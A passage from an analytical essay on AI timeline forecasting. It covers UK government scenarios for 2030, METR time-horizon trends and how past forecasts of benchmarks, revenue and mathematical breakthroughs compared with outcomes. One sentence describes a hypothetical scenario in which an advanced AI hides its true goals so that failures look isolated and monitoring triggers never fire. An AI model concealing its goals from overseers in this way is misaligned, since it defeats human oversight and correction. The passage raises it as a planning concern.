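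A working month is about 167 hours, or 14 times the horizon of February 2026. At seven months per doubling, models would need 3.8 doublings to reach that length and would do so in spring 2028, more than two years before the end of 2030. If the trend held through 2030, the horizon would then be about 3,750 hours, or nearly two working years.

Measured by time horizons alone, the middle trajectory therefore looks more like a slowdown than a continuation, unless "or longer" means much longer. (The office also gives a horizon of four minutes for March 2024. Together with the 12 hours, that implies a doubling every three months, which would make the difference greater still. The four-minute figure probably belongs to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4.)

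The office can reasonably reply that its trajectories cover all cognitive work, while METR measures tidy software tasks at a 50% success rate. It warns that the scenarios are "not a simple extrapolation from any single benchmark", a sensible choice given how much messier ordinary work is. Still, a minister who reads "progress continues" may think the office has simply extended a trend, when it has judged how far that trend applies.

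### What changed between the two editions

Four of the 2026 scenarios are descendants of earlier ones, and the capability scores of two of them have fallen:

| 2026 scenario | Closest scenario in the first edition | Capability, first edition | Capability, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 3 | 1 |
| Augmented Growth | None | – | 3 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 |
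| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, with parts of Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 and 5 | 5 |

If anything, the Government Office for Science now expects more from AI, even though the average capability score fell from 3.6 to 2.6. A score of 1 means the lowest outcome that the office considers plausible for 2030, and that minimum has risen. In AI Disappoints, as described in the first edition, capabilities had improved "somewhat" since the early 2020s. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity.

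The higher minimum resembles LEAP's "slow" scenario, which Bouchard criticised for including a good deal of progress. It creates the same problem, because the set no longer includes a future in which AI stalls almost at once, and some people expect that future. The office may well be right to leave it out, since some of what happens in Slow Burn is close to what AI could already do in 2026. But by leaving it out, the office is forecasting that AI will not stall so soon, even though it says the scenarios are not predictions.

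In Augmented Growth, a new scenario, AI progress continues, people stay involved in most decisions, unemployment remains stable and the economy booms. The Government Office for Science added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities than the first edition, which was deliberately pessimistic.

To make room, the office merged the two scenarios with the most capable AI. In the first edition, one scored 1 for safety and the other scored 4. Now the only scenario with top capability scores 1 for security. Officials who use the new set can no longer test a plan against very fast progress with reasonably safe systems, and may come to think that fast progress is always dangerous.

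The office also made job displacement a separate uncertainty; previously it was part of adoption. Augmented Growth depends on this distinction, because combining the two made it hard to describe a world in which everyone uses AI and few people lose their jobs.

(The list of changes has a small error. It gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario itself has a 3.)

### Other ways of using scenarios

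The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has also written five scenarios for advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers the disagreement more briefly, with a range of possibilities from a plateau to rapid acceleration. A range is quicker to read than five stories and conveys the uncertainty about speed just as well. But it is less useful for planning, because the consequences of a plateau depend on who controls the technology and how widely people use it.

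The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, sets out a course of action that a small team recommends, along with the team's own odds. The Government Office for Science uses the term "backcasting" for a similar exercise, in which planners choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. Someone can recommend a course while thinking governments are unlikely to follow it, so a recommended future shouldn't count as a prediction. The odds shouldn't count as an expert panel's finding either, because they come from one team, many of whose members have worked together for years.

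### Testing a plan and setting triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments test their plans against several futures and decide in advance what would make them revise those plans. The Government Office for Science similarly advises officials to ask, for each scenario, whether the plan still works, where it fails, and what they would need to measure to know which future is approaching.

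Suppose an education ministry plans to train many more junior accountants. In Slow Burn, the gentlest scenario for workers, accountancy is already one of the hardest-hit fields, and the most junior roles are affected most. In Open Frontier, finance and professional services lay off junior staff. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, entry-level hiring has collapsed in many sectors. Workers fare better in Augmented Growth, but AI still replaces many people in routine jobs. The plan looks risky in all five scenarios, so the ministry can drop it without deciding when human-level AI will arrive.

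Other plans do well in some scenarios and badly in others. A welfare reform that relies on income tax could work in Slow Burn, but in Transformation Economy revenue falls just as more people need help. A trigger can be useful for such plans. It consists of a measurement, a level that counts as a warning, and an action that the ministry has agreed to take when the measurement reaches that level.

A trigger has to give enough warning. If an action takes L years and the ministry needs the result by year T, the warning must come by T − L. Suppose new colleges take three years to open and large numbers of office workers could lose their jobs from 2029, as in Transformation Economy. The ministry would have to start by 2026. If it waited for the job losses, the colleges would open in 2032.

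Early warning would be hard because all five scenarios could look much alike from outside until about 2028, and tests of AI capability might not show which one was under way. Progress in both slow scenarios falters only after 2028, and the sudden changes in the two most disruptive ones begin in 2029. A ministry might do better to watch for causes, such as a shortage of chips or a rising share of AI research done by AI. It could also draft the law and choose the sites for the colleges early, while that costs little, and spend large sums only after a warning.

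Some warning signs may never appear. In the Take-Off scenario, the most advanced system hides its true goals, its failures look like isolated incidents, and repairs seem to work, so a trigger based on the number of serious safety failures wouldn't go off in the scenario where it was needed most.

Outsiders may also be unable to measure whether a trigger has been met. Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards is one such trigger, and METR could check it only because the company gave METR's researchers access. A government that ties its plans to the pace of research inside a company needs a right to inspect that company's research.

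### The missing probabilities

The Government Office for Science considers the likelihood of each of the five scenarios "outside the scope" of its work. It argues that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and calculating probabilities can't help. Scenarios can also overlap, and the real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another. Their percentages wouldn't have to add up to 100%, so it isn't clear what they would mean.

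Readers will assign odds to the scenarios anyway. Five scenarios of similar length look equally likely, and a reader who treats them that way gives Take-Off a 20% chance by 2030. LEAP defines AGI as roughly comparable to the capability in Take-Off, and its experts' medians imply that the chance of AGI won't reach 20% until 2039. If the reader weights the three trajectories equally instead of the five scenarios, the chance of a take-off rises to 33%. The difference between 20% and 33% depends entirely on how many scenarios the office chose to write for each trajectory.

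Vivid scenarios add to the problem. When the Government Office for Science tried out its first set on members of the public, it reported that participants "found risks easier to imagine" and had more trouble grasping the opportunities. The study was small and quick, but the result is unsurprising, because a machine that secretly plots to stay in control is more memorable than a gradual improvement in public services.

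Detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a scenario has six independent features, each with a 70% chance of coming true, the chance of all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. *AI 2027* had a similar problem because its title named a year earlier than Kokotajlo's own median. Scenarios are still useful, because people remember stories and ignore dry probabilities, and because much of a planner's job is getting officials to think about an unfamiliar future at all. But they should give the odds alongside the story.

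The UK document still includes judgments about likelihood. The Government Office for Science expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which counts against the Open Frontier scenario, where many companies and countries compete. It also says AI systems will "likely" be more autonomous by 2030. These judgments would be more useful to readers if the office stated them beside the scenarios they affect.

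The health department went further when it adapted the scenarios for its own planning, assuming high AI capability and keeping only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That makes sense for finding a health service's weak points, since the slow scenarios put less strain on it. But using only these three to decide how much to spend would treat slow progress as impossible, and the AI Impacts and LEAP results are strong reasons not to do that.

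One way to choose between plans without probabilities is to pick the one that would lose the least if it proved to be the wrong choice. For example, a retraining scheme might cost £1 billion and save £4 billion if AI displaced large numbers of office workers by 2030, but save nothing otherwise. Building it unnecessarily wastes £1 billion, while failing to build it when it is needed forgoes a net £3 billion, so this rule favours building it. But the rule gives the same answer whether the chance of mass displacement is 50% or 0.5%, so the most extreme scenario in the set determines the choice.

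The scheme is worth building if p, the probability of the £4 billion benefit, is above 25%, because p × £4 billion must exceed the £1 billion cost. People who disagree about timelines will disagree about p. An adviser who puts it at 10% would oppose the scheme, and one who puts it at 60% would support it. If the scheme cost £200 million, p would only have to exceed 5%, and both would support it. If it cost £3 billion, p would have to exceed 75%, and both would oppose it. Their disagreement about dates affects the decision only if the cost is between £400 million and £2.4 billion.

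## Forecasts that can already be scored

If one adviser puts the chance of mass displacement at 10% and another at 60%, a minister might ask which of them has forecast better in the past. Under the stricter definitions, human-level AI hasn't arrived, so neither can point to a correct date for it, and every predicted date that has passed was wrong. Forecasters do have track records on nearer-term questions, such as test scores and company revenue, but it's unclear how well those records predict the accuracy of their dates for human-level AI.

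### Sixty years of predicted dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 257 predictions about AI, the oldest from 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected them from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Only 95 gave a date for AI with abilities comparable to a person's. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a year by which such AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that year.

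Just over a third of the predictions (34 of 95) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. A cynical explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work sound relevant but can't be proved wrong before she retires. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another cynical theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

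Armstrong and Sotala's most striking finding, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains the error, and Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. They thought one column identified experts, but it recorded how each person had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one of the options. Ray Kurzweil and four other people were counted as both experts and non-experts.

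Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field. Dates 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54% of AGI researchers' predictions and 47% of futurists', but only 27% of other AI researchers'. He called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact shares don't mean much, but the other AI researchers seem less prone to predicting dates in that range than the original paper implied.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes other weaknesses in the collection. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and entries that weren't about general AI, added a few predictions, and ended up with 65. These are also public statements, and someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has little reason to publish a date. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly ten years later.

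Armstrong and Sotala also looked at the 15 predictions that had already failed, and found them spread over much the same time horizons as the rest. This suggests that people were still choosing dates in the old way, but it doesn't show that the newer dates were wrong. No prediction due by 2012 could have succeeded, however good its reasoning, because human-level AI didn't exist. Someone who predicts it "in 20 years" every year might eventually be right after decades of being wrong. The median of the 95 predicted dates was 2030, which hasn't passed yet.

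One of their arguments, which doesn't depend on the spreadsheet, is that experts judge well when they do the same task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Nobody gets this feedback on forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but forecasters do get it on predictions about the next year or two.

### Test scores and revenue

AI researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of progress. The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked them to forecast 32 specific milestones. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared those forecasts with events and judged them "just right" overall.

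More recent forecasts have mostly been too low. The table combines forecasts from LEAP, the standing panel, with those from a public survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the survey forecasts. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Revenue is annualised, meaning the current rate is extended over a full year.

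| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest median) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average for every group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
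| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest median) | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives the later FrontierMath score, the programming score and the 2026 revenue, which he takes from Epoch AI's company data. His 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 matches Epoch AI's figure.

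Todd's account of the time horizon is a little too hard on the panel. He writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached that in April. The Forecasting Research Institute dates the result to 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart. Todd may be counting from the model's announcement. The model's horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes exceeded the public's median forecast but not the experts' or superforecasters'. Still, the horizon was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April, so most of the growth expected by December came within three weeks. The survey closed on 11 May, so a few late respondents may have seen the result before they answered.

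Overall, Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the speed of AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He estimates that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18. That error is small for a short-term forecast, but if the same factor of up to three applied to a five-year forecast, the wait could be 15 years.

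He isn't a neutral judge. He joined LEAP in August 2025, so he is grading a panel he sits on. He had also published an article in March 2025 arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and a finding that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow supports that argument. But he also grades himself harshly. He counts three of his formal forecasts as within his stated range and two as much too slow, and he thinks his forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

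Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often settled halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by a fixed number of points each year, but low scores on a new test often grow more like something that doubles, at least until they approach the ceiling. If a score has risen from 5% to 10% in a year, adding 5 points a year gives 25% three years later, while doubling every year gives 80%.

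The AI Digest respondents did better on FrontierMath than Todd did, though they answered months earlier. Most of the 421 had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Some of their forecasts were also too low and others too high. They predicted 62% on cybersecurity tasks, where the actual result was 82%, and 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, where it was 80.9%. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

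### The mathematics forecast

The largest error is in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Twenty-one months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one. If the proof is right, the forecast was about 28 years too late.

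The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours and produced an example of a flow that does. Another model then took 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains that the example relies on a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, which the prize rules allow.

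Press reports were more certain than the evidence allowed. Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), presented the result as settled. A day later, Conover's *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (2026) was more careful. In November, *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician's survey of the field, still listed the result as "to be confirmed".

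The proof is public and has passed OpenAI's own Lean check, but mathematicians haven't generally accepted it. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person still has to confirm that this statement matches the real problem. For its prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute also requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Official recognition can't come before late 2028.

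The forecast no longer depends on that one proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Techno-Science reports that the next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the proof is valid and proves the right statement. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said on 25 November that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking the statement, but this is probably a mistake, given how specific the account of the joint confirmation is. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was 98% or 99% confident in the proof.

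On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, one that involves no outside force. Two days later, nobody outside their team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

Whether these proofs settle a forecast depends on its wording.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Central forecast | Position in late November 2026 |
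|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem | About 2054 | Met if OpenAI's proof stands; arguable for Riemann, where Alpöge chose the approach |
| LEAP, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps | 60% by 2040 | Met if either proof stands |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | December 2035 | Open until a journal publishes |

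The researchers' forecast of 2054 was much later than the other two. Murphy and colleagues report the LEAP figure, and the Metaculus date comes from *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which had only 17 forecasters. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who saw the progress coming, though Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

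Some of the error was probably unavoidable. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress from steady work and money, from progress that needs a new insight, which is far harder to date. In 2012 they gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, was among the boldest forecasts of 2025. Todd reports that its authors have since assessed it and found that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At that pace, an event the scenario places 24 months after publication would happen after 27 to 34 months. The scenario underestimated revenue, forecasting $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was taking in about $65 billion.

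The authors chose what to measure and how to combine the measurements, so someone else might get a different percentage, but they themselves judge that events have moved more slowly than the scenario predicted. Its most dramatic events, in which AI takes over AI research, are set in 2027 and can't yet be scored.

Other early forecasts failed. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that as missed, along with Amodei's claim that AI would be writing 90% of code and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. This small, anonymous website had settled five forecasts by September 2026, and one had come true. That was a bet Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made against Christiano that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by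 2025.

A success rate of one in five is compatible with Todd's finding that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, because the ledger records only whether a forecast came true by its deadline. A forecast that comes true three months late gets the same mark as one that never does.

The ledger's remaining miss also shows how much a verdict depends on the grader's choice of measure. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger grades him on employment, and the number of US radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase refutes his advice about training, but it doesn't measure whether a machine reads scans better than a radiologist does.

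Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 failed predictions made by 30 people since 1950, and 21 of the predictions date from 2016 or later. The list can't give a success rate because it contains only failures, but it shows that people kept making overconfident predictions after the early decades of the field.

Forecasters who expected little early effect on the wider economy have also done well. Todd, like most others, expected that AI wouldn't have changed GDP or employment much by now, and he says it hasn't. He wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on "pretty much as normal for a while". AI has spread at work a little faster than people expected. It assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most had forecast 4%, but the difference is far too small to transform national statistics.

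### Whether a 2050 date is too late

Even if experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, that alone doesn't show that their median forecast of 2050 for AGI is too late.

Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster expects AI to master the existing tests by 2030 and to need another 20 years for everything the tests leave out, which puts human-level AI in 2050. AI then masters the tests in a year and a half instead of five years. If her 20-year estimate didn't depend on how quickly AI would master the tests, her new date is 2046. If she overestimated both periods by the same proportion, the full 25 years shrinks to seven and a half, and her new date is 2032.

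To move her forecast from 2050 to 2032, she has to believe that the tests measure most of what still separates AI from people, or at least that whatever raised the scores will shorten the remaining time in proportion. Erdil doubts this, so he forecasts a late date. Epoch AI cites him and Lifland as disagreeing about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI, so fast benchmark progress can't settle their disagreement.

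The AI Digest survey comes closest to a direct test. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates was slightly more accurate, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the survey provides very little evidence about people who expect it in 2050 or 2080.

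Trusting the group with the better recent record doesn't favour an early date either. By Todd's account, superforecasters underestimated progress more than experts did, yet in LEAP the superforecasters' median date for AGI is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. LEAP's members gave these dates in spring 2026, when they could already know that FrontierMath scores had reached 40%, so their answers may include some correction for earlier surprises, but not for the autumn's results in mathematics.

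Some evidence suggests that progress in mathematics and code doesn't carry over well to other work. In 2025 many people in the industry hoped that training models on these subjects, where a computer can check the answer, would make them better at messier tasks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how those hopes faded over the year, as the gains mostly stayed in the fields used for training. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

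Even within mathematics, the scores overstate what AI can do. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that models answer 94% of FrontierMath's ordinary problems, but that by the autumn AI had solved only ten of the 49 open problems Epoch AI has posed, five alone and five with human help. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) argues that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that its creative core is discovering and understanding concepts.

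Revenue is the best evidence for the premise, because customers pay for usefulness. In 2025, revenue beat the forecasts by more than most test scores did, though it may come largely from programming, a field where answers are easy to check. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled also supports an earlier date, because faster AI research could shorten the wait for abilities that no current test measures.

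### How few outcomes there are

If six independent quantities were each as likely to beat a forecast as to fall short of it, all six would beat it only once in 64 tries. But scores and revenue aren't independent. The same few companies built the models behind all of them, over the same two years, and Epoch AI notes that results on the tests in its survey tend to rise together. A standard formula gives the number of independent outcomes that *n* related ones are worth:

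effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between them. With six outcomes and a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, the answer is 1.2. The recent misses are therefore closer to one big surprise, that the faster progress of 2024 continued, than to half a dozen small ones.

The long-range record is even thinner. The 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's study all failed because of a single fact, that human-level AI didn't exist by 2012. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can check whether events that forecasters call 50% likely happen half the time. When human-level AI arrives, it will simultaneously resolve every forecast that uses the same definition, though arrival in 2035 wouldn't by itself prove a median forecast of 2050 wrong.
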